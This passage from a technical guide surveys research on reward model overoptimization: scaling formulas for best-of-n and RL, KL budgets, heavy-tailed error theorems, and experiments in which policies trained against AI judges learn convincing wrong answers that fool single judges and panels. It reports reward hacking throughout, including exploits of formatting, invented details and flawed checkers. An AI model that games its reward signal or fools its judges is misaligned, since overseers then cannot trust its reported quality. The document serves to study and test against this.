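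Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0. For RL, a − b log d − b = 0. The examples below use invented coefficients:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score R | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| d at the peak | a / (2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| R at the peak | a² / (4b) | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
| Example | a = 1, b = 0.2 | a = 1, b = 0.4 |
| Peak in the example | d = 2.5, KL = 6.25 nats, R = 1.25 | d ≈ 4.48, KL ≈ 20 nats, R ≈ 1.79 |
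| All gains lost in the example | d = 5, KL = 25 nats | d ≈ 12.2, KL ≈ 148 nats |

In the example, the reference score under best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The score would lose all its gains at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Even with n = 60,000, it would be 1.16, only 7% below its peak. Best-of-n can therefore show that a decline has begun, but observing a collapse requires training the policy.

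Both formulas are linear in a and b, so they are easy to fit. Dividing by d gives R/d = a − b d for best-of-n and R/d = a − b log d for RL, so plotting R/d against d or log d, respectively, should give a straight line with slope −b. A clear bend in that line means the formula doesn't describe the run, so the fitted peak is unreliable.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it later predicted their result at n = 60,000 well. That prediction is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen. They found no satisfactory formula for the signal's own score.

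### What moves the curve

Larger reward models held up better. With the 1.2B policy and 90,000 comparisons, both coefficients of the best-of-n formula changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For RL, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for every size, and only b fell as the reward model grew. The RL peak depends exponentially on b, so small changes in b have a large effect. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises its height from 1.79 to 2.24.

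More data also helped, but only past a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size stayed close to chance, and optimizing against them gained little. Repeating the data made no difference. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while one pass over 8,000 comparisons reached 0.655. Larger reward models didn't need much less data to cross the threshold, though the researchers mention internal results that contradict this.

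"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies with 1.2B and 6B parameters. Gao et al. had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner, but the reference score peaked at almost the same KL for both, with almost the same gap between the signal's score and the reference's. The 6B policy started from a higher reference score and gained less. Because the paper compared only two sizes, this is weak evidence about policies hundreds of times larger.

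The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It made the reference score level off earlier, but it didn't change that score at any given KL. The penalty also raised the signal's own score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, but it fits Liu and colleagues' runs, in which no penalty prevented the collapse.

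These results come from one set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings, although Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves in a second environment, where models answer questions using web searches. They also caution that reward models' scores are substantially correlated, so a human reference might diverge from the signal earlier.

### Why nats do not compare across methods

It is tempting to say that a signal "survived 10 nats" and leave it there. But RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also for the same damage. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. (A convenient consequence is that checkpoints at equal intervals of steps are also about equally spaced in d.)

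Gao and colleagues explain why KL is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing the signal's score or the reference score. A well-aimed change can also alter the policy's behavior substantially while adding few nats. When they plotted the reference score against the signal's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though RL started with a larger gap between the scores and later peaked at a higher reference score.

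Training and best-of-n selection can also exploit different errors. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen policy against a reward model built on the same base model. By the end of training, formatting accounted for 35% of the reward that the reference did not support. Best-of-n selection showed no such effect, since it can only choose among outputs that the starting policy already produces. Best-of-n results at any KL are therefore weak evidence about errors that a policy has to learn to exploit.

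### Training directly on preferences

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting policy. The trained policy then implies a reward for each response, equal to a constant β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting policy.

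In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimization even though these algorithms have no separate signal to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and seven values of β for each. As the reference, they used the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

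For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs that allowed the policy to move far often did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO or SLiC, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or none. The 1B model started to decline almost immediately. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size, but in these methods the policy also acts as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

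Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. A good fit to data like these therefore can't show whether the RL or best-of-n formula is right, and the two can put the peak in different places.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how often the reward implied by the policy agreed with the preference labels. This accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO the relation was weak, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Choosing a checkpoint by this accuracy would have worked little better than choosing one at random.

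### What later tests confirm and revise

The rise and fall also appears in newer set-ups. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for 6,000 steps and used a 7B reward model as the reference. Past a KL of about 200 nats, the policy's reference score fell below zero. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons for three further rounds prevented the collapse but left some overoptimization. They also compared the full distributions of signal and reference scores, and found that the mismatch grew again at high KL in every round, even where the averages were close.

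Researchers still routinely use the best-of-n version to compare reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models on 1,000 prompts, with n ranging from 1 to 405 (0 to 5 nats). Of the three, the conventional model gave its selected outputs the highest scores, but those outputs had the lowest reference scores.

The fall can also come quickly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO runs against a flawed automatic checker, each of which sampled only 320 responses. The share of test outputs that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This speed partly reflects the starting policy, since 56% of its accepted outputs were already wrong. The number of steps or samples is a poor measure of pressure unless we also know how common the exploit was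 before training.

Other results revise the picture. A reference score need not fall for a signal to fail, as the runs by Wang and colleagues show. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps with a KL penalty, and averaged two 8B reward models to get the reference. They then calculated how much of the signal's gain was unbacked:

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in reference score) / (gain in signal's score)

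Both gains are in standard deviations. A share of 0 means all the improvement is real, 1 means none of it is, and anything above 1 means true quality has fallen. The researchers leave the share out when the signal's gain is below 0.25, because small errors would dominate it.

In one run, the unbacked share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, while the reference score stayed flat from around step 370. Across the four pairings of policy and reward model, the final unbacked shares were 41% to 66%, but the reference score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute these small declines to the KL penalty. An exploratory run with a penalty one-fifth as strong did show a larger drop (0.067) than runs with stronger penalties (at most 0.007), but these are single runs and the differences are small.

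Someone who looked only for a fall in the reference score would have passed these reward models, but the policies had got worse in ways the average did not show. When asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, policies trained against the Qwen-based reward model invented details 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% before training. Those trained against the Llama-based one invented details far less often, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. Questions without an answer were rare among the evaluation prompts, so inventing answers to them lowered the average only slightly.

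Not every imperfect signal produces a hump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among outputs, such as best-of-n. Depending on the conditions, true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A signal that scores every output exactly one point too high is harmless, because it still ranks them perfectly. The effect of a signal's errors depends on how they relate to the outputs that optimization favors. The next section explains why they so often produce a downturn.

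Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, responses have normally distributed true quality with standard deviation σ, somebody compares M pairs, and the policy may move at most K nats. They prove that the gain in average quality can't exceed

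σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit arises because a policy that has barely moved can't be much better. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy can't do better than the best of those. Past K ≈ log(2pM), extra movement can't raise the ceiling, and the data no longer tell the policy which way to go.

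They tested the dependence on data with a 70B reward model as the reference, signals with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each signal they found the peak of the best-of-n curve, with n up to 8,192. The peak grew in line with √(log M). For the 0.6B signal, this fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.990 for log M, so √(log M) and log M are too close to tell apart. For the larger signals, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

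Either way, returns diminish sharply, since increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The close fit also suggests there is little or no dead zone below 2,000 comparisons like the one Gao and colleagues reported, perhaps because the newer signals started from far better pretrained models. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, though, so nobody yet knows whether the rule holds under RL.

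### Controls for a credible test

A curve from a single run can mislead in either direction. Four controls deal with the most likely reasons.

1. Run several seeds. Three is common, and Wolf and colleagues used eight for nearly all their methods. The difference is larger than it sounds. If the spread between runs stays the same, a 95% interval for the mean is about three times as wide with three seeds as with eight. Runs also reach the same KL at different steps, so Wolf and colleagues grouped the checkpoints by KL before averaging. If the claim is about a way of building signals and not about one particular signal, the test should retrain the signal as well as the policy for each seed.

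2. Train one policy on the reference itself, with everything else unchanged. If that policy doesn't improve either, the training set-up is at fault, and a flat curve under the signal says nothing about the signal. If it does improve, its gain shows what the signal could have achieved. Wang and colleagues included such a run, with two seeds. Because the reference had served as the reward, they compared the final policies using two judges from a different model family.

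3. Apply enough pressure to pass the peak. In the best-of-n example above, a test that stopped at n = 1,000 would end at 5.9 nats, just short of the peak at 6.25, and show a reference score that never fell. For RL, the exponential in the peak formula makes it risky to estimate the peak from the rising part of the curve alone. If the reference score still hasn't turned when the budget runs out, the claim should say so, for example "no decline up to 60 nats of PPO". The run should at least go well beyond the pressure that the developer plans to use in practice.

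4. Check that the policy had room to improve. When there is little real quality to gain, almost any rise in the signal's score comes from its errors, and the signal looks worse than it would elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the unbacked share was 61% and 66% for the Llama policy but 41% and 43% for the Qwen policy, and they attribute most of the difference to the weaker Llama policy having less real quality to gain. The opposite mistake is to use prompts that the policy already answers almost perfectly, which leave few wrong outputs for the signal to accept. A cheap check is to draw, say, 64 outputs per prompt from the starting policy and pick the best by the reference score. If these are hardly better than random ones, the test needs different prompts or a different policy. A large gap shows that better answers are within the policy's reach, so a signal that fails to lead it there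 is at fault.

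## Why the score and true quality separate, and how far a curve can be extrapolated

Every test stops at some amount of optimization pressure, and the developer may later want to train for longer or with a different algorithm. Whether the measured curve can predict the results of that training depends on why the score and true quality separate. Some kinds of error only reduce the gain in quality, while others turn it into a loss, possibly at a pressure far above the point where the test stopped.

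### Noise wastes effort but causes no downturn

In the simplest case, an output's score is its true quality X plus a random error Z that has nothing to do with quality. If both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that outputs with score s have an average quality of

mean(X) + (s − mean(X) − mean(Z)) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With Var(X) = 1 and Var(Z) = 0.25, the last factor is 0.8, so true quality rises by 4 when the score rises by 5. With Var(Z) = 4, it rises by only 1. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. It can make optimization very inefficient, but the factor is never negative, so more noise flattens the curve without making it slope downward.

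In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reference scores rose and then fell, so they concluded that there was another cause. They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart. They attribute the shortfall in the early slope of their fitted curves mostly to noise, and the later bend mostly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data.

### What the highest scores say about quality

For best-of-n, the condition for a downturn is exact. As in the derivation of the KL formula, let u be an output's rank by score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at that rank. The expected quality of the selected output is then

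∫ Q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du

At n = 64, about half the weight in this average falls on the top 1% of ranks. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than Q. The curve can fall only if, somewhere in the ranking, higher-scoring outputs are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

A small example shows which errors do this. Half the outputs for a prompt are good (quality 1), half are bad (quality 0), and each score is the quality plus an independent error. The table gives the share of good outputs among those with a particular score:

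| Score | Normal errors (standard deviation 1) | Laplace errors (scale 1) | Student's t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

To score 5, a bad output needs an error of 5 and a good one needs an error of 4. Under the normal distribution, an error of 5 is 90 times rarer than one of 4, so the output is almost certainly good. Under the Laplace distribution, each extra point makes an error 2.7 times rarer, however large the error already is. Student's t distribution produces large values much more often. An error of 20 is only 1.2 times rarer than one of 19, so a score of 20 is weak evidence of quality.

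Gui and colleagues prove that the same three patterns hold whenever quality is bounded and errors are independent. As n grows, quality approaches the best available if the errors are normal, levels off if they are Laplace, and returns to the average of unselected outputs if they follow a distribution like Student's t.

### Why a small KL budget may give no protection

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Formally, eᵗˣ × P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Student's t is heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

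Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty does not limit how high a policy can score if the scores of the starting policy's outputs are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any target score and any KL budget above zero, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the budget. The theorem assumes that the policy writes one token at a time and that the score depends only on the finished text, both of which are normal in RLHF. It does not assume that error and quality are independent. If true quality is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from errors, the average quality of such policies approaches the starting policy's as the budget shrinks to zero.

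To see how this works, suppose the starting policy produces a score above t with probability t⁻³. A new policy behaves in the same way, except that it produces such outputs with probability 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to its average score, and costs approximately

(10/t) × log((10/t) / t⁻³) nats

The KL divergence is 0.16 nats at t = 1,000 and only 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000, although the new policy makes outputs with the larger error ten trillion times more likely than before. KL multiplies the new policy's probability of an output by only the logarithm of this factor, so getting the same gain in score from an error a thousand times larger lowers the KL divergence. At t = 1,000,000, all but one in 100,000 outputs stay as they were, so quality barely changes. With a normal tail, the logarithm would grow like t²/2 and the KL divergence would be about 5t, or 5,000 nats at t = 1,000.

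The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely keep increasing both the score and the KL divergence. This failure can't happen when the score is bounded, so it can't affect a judge that grades from 0 to 9. But a bounded score doesn't prevent other failures, since Liu and colleagues' policies earned nines for worthless refusals.

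Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed.

They then measured the tails of two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would be 13 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 points. This suggests the errors were light-tailed, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

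### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed error is unlikely to explain the downturn that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the downturn occurs because error and quality are not independent, since outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. Light tails don't help much when error depends on quality, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, only outputs of middling quality have noisy scores. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling outputs with large positive errors, so true quality stops growing.

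Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze the case of right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and eventually falls toward zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

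n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average and σ_c = 1:

| σ_w | Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one | n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 76% | none |
| 1.2 | 74% | about 270,000 |
| 1.25 | 73% | about 3,000 |
| 1.5 | 71% | about 7 |

The formula is a rough approximation, especially for small n, and n* isn't the exact peak. But the table shows that static accuracy is a poor predictor of where the downturn occurs. The accuracy a developer would measure on pairs of right and wrong answers (second column) changes by five percentage points while n* goes from 7 to infinity. In a simulation by Gui and colleagues, a signal that ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time still failed because its errors were larger for worse outputs.

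### Correlation under the starting policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with true reward on the behavior of a chosen base policy. It defines reward hacking as the case where a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated in ordinary traffic. But when the cars were trained to maximize speed, they learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reflect it. In an RLHF experiment, a larger reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.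 The base policy had a true reward of 16.4, and training on the proxy without regularization reduced it to 9.2.

The correlation can be high and still mislead. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Output 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
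| Output 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under these probabilities, score and quality have a correlation of 0.88. Average quality is 0.74 without selection and rises to 0.84 at n = 4, because best-of-n avoids the second output. It is below 0.74 from n = 19 on and is 0.47 at n = 100, because by then the third output is nearly always among the candidates.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much improvement a correlation r does guarantee. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

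true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which averages how many times more likely the new policy makes its outputs, minus one. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. An output that becomes 1,000 times more likely counts as 999 in χ² but only 6.9 in KL. The policy in the t = 1,000,000 example above has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats and a χ² of about 100 million.

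For best-of-n without ties, χ² equals (n − 1)² / (2n − 1). With r = 0.8 and normally distributed scores, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.37 standard deviations at n = 10 and 0.05 at n = 20. At n = 25, it no longer guarantees a gain. Quality may still improve there, but an initial correlation of 0.8 can't rule out a decline. Many tests in the previous section went to n = 1,000 or beyond, where the correlation can't replace measuring the curve.

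### No imperfect signal is safe for every policy

A better signal delays the downturn but probably can't rule it out. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. They prove that over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, this holds only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help.

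The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. The proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable if the robot cleans each room either always or never, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, gets a proxy score of 0.6 and has a true value of 0.6. Cleaning the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time gets a lower proxy score, 0.5, but has a higher true value, 1.5.

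Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts any reversal, however small or unlikely to occur in training, so a hackable proxy may never cause harm in practice. They also prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there are useful unhackable proxies that don't match the true reward exactly. A signal can therefore rank every checkpoint in a test correctly and still be hackable by a policy outside the test.

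### What the amount of preference data can and can't predict

Aouad and colleagues propose a ceiling on the gain in quality. The ceiling depends on the KL budget K, the number of comparisons M and the fraction p of responses that suit a prompt. In their model, the developer has to choose the comparisons before knowing the prompt.

Even so, they prove that a gain of the same order as the ceiling is achievable. The developer compares every pair within a fixed set of about √(2M) responses to rank them completely, and the policy picks the best suitable response that its KL budget allows. When the budget and the amount of relevant data are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. A similar result holds for noisy labels, but the guarantee is weaker for small budgets.

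While K is the tighter limit, the ceiling grows with √K. This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the reference score rises roughly in proportion to d. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K near log(pM), where the budget and data limits are roughly equal. For the 90,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' main experiments, the ceiling stops rising at about 12 nats if p = 1 and at 7.5 nats if p = 0.01. Nobody can measure p directly, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a known budget than for choosing an initial one. With ten times as much data, the budget can rise by about 2.3 nats, at least for best-of-n.

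The theorem limits the gain but doesn't imply a later decline. In the construction that achieves the gain, the signal scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons. Every policy's average score then equals its average quality, so optimizing the score can't reduce quality. Quality declines only if the signal scores unfamiliar responses higher than the comparisons justify. The size of that error depends on how the reward model generalizes, which M and K don't determine.

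*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives from a related model that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy does worse than one acting without any information, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. An agent with limited capability can benefit from even a little information. This supports the idea of a safe range, but not any particular number of nats.

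### What a tester may infer

The evidence supports interpolation within the tested range. If the reference score rose steadily across checkpoints at 10, 20 and 30 nats, it is reasonable to expect the score at 25 nats to fall between those at 20 and 30, given the same signal, optimizer, starting policy and kind of prompt.

Extrapolating beyond the measured range is less reliable, because the highest ranks, which matter more as n grows, have had almost no influence on the curve so far. Gui and colleagues show that if two signals have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of ranks, their best-of-n curves differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of quality. For δ = 0.0001, that is 1% of the range of quality at n = 100, which few tests could detect. At n = 60,000, it is 99.8%, so one signal could be excellent and the other useless.

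Their simulations include such a case. With Student's t errors, theory predicts that every curve eventually loses its gains. By n = 512, all the curves with six or fewer degrees of freedom had turned down, but none of those with 30 had. Gao and colleagues successfully extrapolated from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000, but this worked because their reward models' errors continued in the same pattern. Anyone who extends a fitted curve is assuming that the errors in their own signal will do the same.

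Testers can partly check the assumption about the error distribution by plotting the logarithm of the share of outputs that score above each value. A curve that bends ever more steeply downward suggests normal errors, a straight line suggests Laplace errors, and a curve that flattens suggests heavy tails. The outputs that the reference marks as right and those it marks as wrong need separate plots, because Yano and colleagues' result depends on which group has the wider spread.

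Another way is to compare the reference quality of the highest-scoring 1% of outputs with the average of all outputs for the same prompts. Gui and colleagues did this for a Tulu reward model on mathematics problems. When the reward model was given both question and answer, the top 1% were 5 percentage points more accurate than average. When it was given only the answer, they were 3 points less accurate, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 6 points between n = 4 and n = 256.

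It is unclear how common such failures are. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model and found few failures, all in code generation, but they had only 32 responses per prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports that best-of-n lost accuracy at large n in selected set-ups on three other benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in general knowledge. On Gui and colleagues' data, a comparison at the top of the ranking was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where limiting n would help, so testers should use it alongside the usual measures.

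Using a best-of-n curve to predict the results of reinforcement learning (RL) requires a further assumption. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times more likely, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that its chance of finding an exploit depends on how often the starting policy produces it. If the starting policy produces an exploit once in a million outputs, best-of-1,000 has a 0.1% chance of finding it for a given prompt. RL has no such limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the score under best-of-n can grow no faster than a power of log n. Best-of-n therefore can't produce the extreme policies in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, so a good best-of-n curve is no evidence that RL will avoid them.

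Sampling from the starting policy has the same limitation. A pool of 100,000 outputs per prompt covers best-of-n up to about 10.5 nats, but an RL run may reach outputs that the starting policy would almost never produce. Testers should therefore repeat the tail measurements on outputs from later checkpoints. A developer who wants to train past the tested range can extend the run in stages and have the reference grade the latest checkpoint's highest-scoring outputs before each new stage.

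## What happens when models are trained against AI judges

A bounded score protects an AI judge from heavy-tailed errors, but the judge still accepts some wrong answers even before training, and training can make such answers more common. Two studies from 2026 measured this on GSM8K, a public set of grade-school math problems. In both, the judge saw the question and the solution but not the answer key, which the researcher used only to check the results.

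### Self-play on grade-school mathematics

Zhou had the same model, Qwen3-4B in the main runs, write answers and judge them. Each of two iterations worked as follows:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model, prompted as a strict grader, scored each answer from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance.
3. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and used DPO to train the model to prefer the accepted ones.

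The model then answered all 1,319 test questions. The first two rows below are averages over three seeds, and the last two come from one seed:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that are right | 21% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Discrimination | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Since the policy and judge were the same model, the judge might have become more lenient during training. To check this, Zhou had the original model judge answers from before and after training on a fixed set of 128 questions. The original model's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, although the number of wrong answers barely changed, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. A low initial rate gave no protection, since the 8B judge started with the lowest false-positive rate (0.44) of the three larger Qwen3 models Zhou tested this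 way and ended with the highest (0.93).

The training algorithm was not the cause either. When Zhou used the answer key to choose the preferred answers and kept everything else the same, the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03.

### The ceiling on the gap

The gap between acceptance and accuracy (A) has a ceiling of 1 − A, which some of Zhou's runs came close to. The identity for the acceptance rate shows when this happens:

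gap = (1 − A) × FPR − A × (1 − TPR)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. If training pushes the false-positive rate toward 1 and leaves accuracy unchanged, the gap approaches 1 − A:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
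| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B, normal reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 | not reported |

The first two rows show the study's main limitation. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the models' thinking mode and making them return only a final answer and a brief trace in a fixed format. With normal reasoning, accuracy before training was 0.76 to 0.88 and the gap was only 0.086 to 0.125. Anyone who quotes the gap of 0.74 should therefore mention the suppressed reasoning.

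Even in the third row, which comes from a single seed, the judge accepted 54% of the few wrong answers. The gap could grow much more with a policy that reasons normally but works on problems it mostly fails. Zhou tested this with best-of-n on recent programming problems, using unit tests as the reference. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs per problem with normal reasoning, then judged them itself. Selecting the program it rated highest raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

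### Why adding similar judges does not help

After training, the 4B policy's wrong answers also fooled larger Qwen judges and a three-judge panel more often, not only the judges from the Llama and Gemma families:

| Judge | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 |
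| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 0.44 | 0.55 |

These figures come from the seed with the mildest result. Averaged over three seeds, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

A panel of judges helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers are convincing and half are clumsy, and each of three judges accepts a convincing one with probability 0.9 and a clumsy one with probability 0.1. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 0.5. All three accept a wrong answer 36.5% of the time, because they tend to accept the same convincing answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, the rate would be 12.5% (0.5³). If training makes every wrong answer convincing, all three accept a wrong answer 73% of the time.

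Zhou proves more generally that if each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, so is any panel whose voting rule never turns an extra acceptance into a rejection. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility. The judges' verdicts on wrong answers were moderately correlated, at 0.29 to 0.38. They unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. Llama, the strictest judge, accepted 57% on its own, so the panel was hardly an improvement. A judge that runs the code it is grading doesn't rely on plausibility in this way, so the proof would not cover it.

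Training against the panel was no better. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the false-positive rate of Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 0.56 to 0.85. Using a single judge from another family did reduce the gap, to 0.40 for a Qwen policy trained against Llama, compared with 0.61 for self-play on the same number of questions. A gap of 0.40 is still large, given that the Llama judge's errors should have been unrelated to the Qwen policy's.

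### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if it was uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. In the next version, the judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accepted only if the two matched. It could still see the policy's solution throughout. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, and the judge's own answer was right 97% of the time. The same change raised a Llama judge's discrimination from 0.08 to 0.91.

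A judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong solution only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it was not shown the policy's answer, which puts the limit at about 7%. Its actual false-positive rate was 71.9%, so it cannot have been working independently, whatever its instructions were. Zhou concludes that being shown the proposed answer drew the judge toward it, an effect known as anchoring.

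Zhou also used the method as a reward in three self-play runs, replacing the judge's score with a check against an answer that the judge had produced without seeing the policy's solution. The check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the false progress, but accuracy still stayed roughly flat over the two iterations.

In its present form, the method needs a final answer that a program can compare, so it can't be used for essays or advice. It also needs a judge that can solve the problems. On the programming problems, having the judge answer first reduced the gap under best-of-16 from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Because the method in effect uses the judge's answers as an answer key, a judge that can solve only 30% of the problems would also reject most of the right answers to the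 rest. This makes the method useful when the judge is the better solver, but developers most need oversight when the policy can solve problems that the judge can't.

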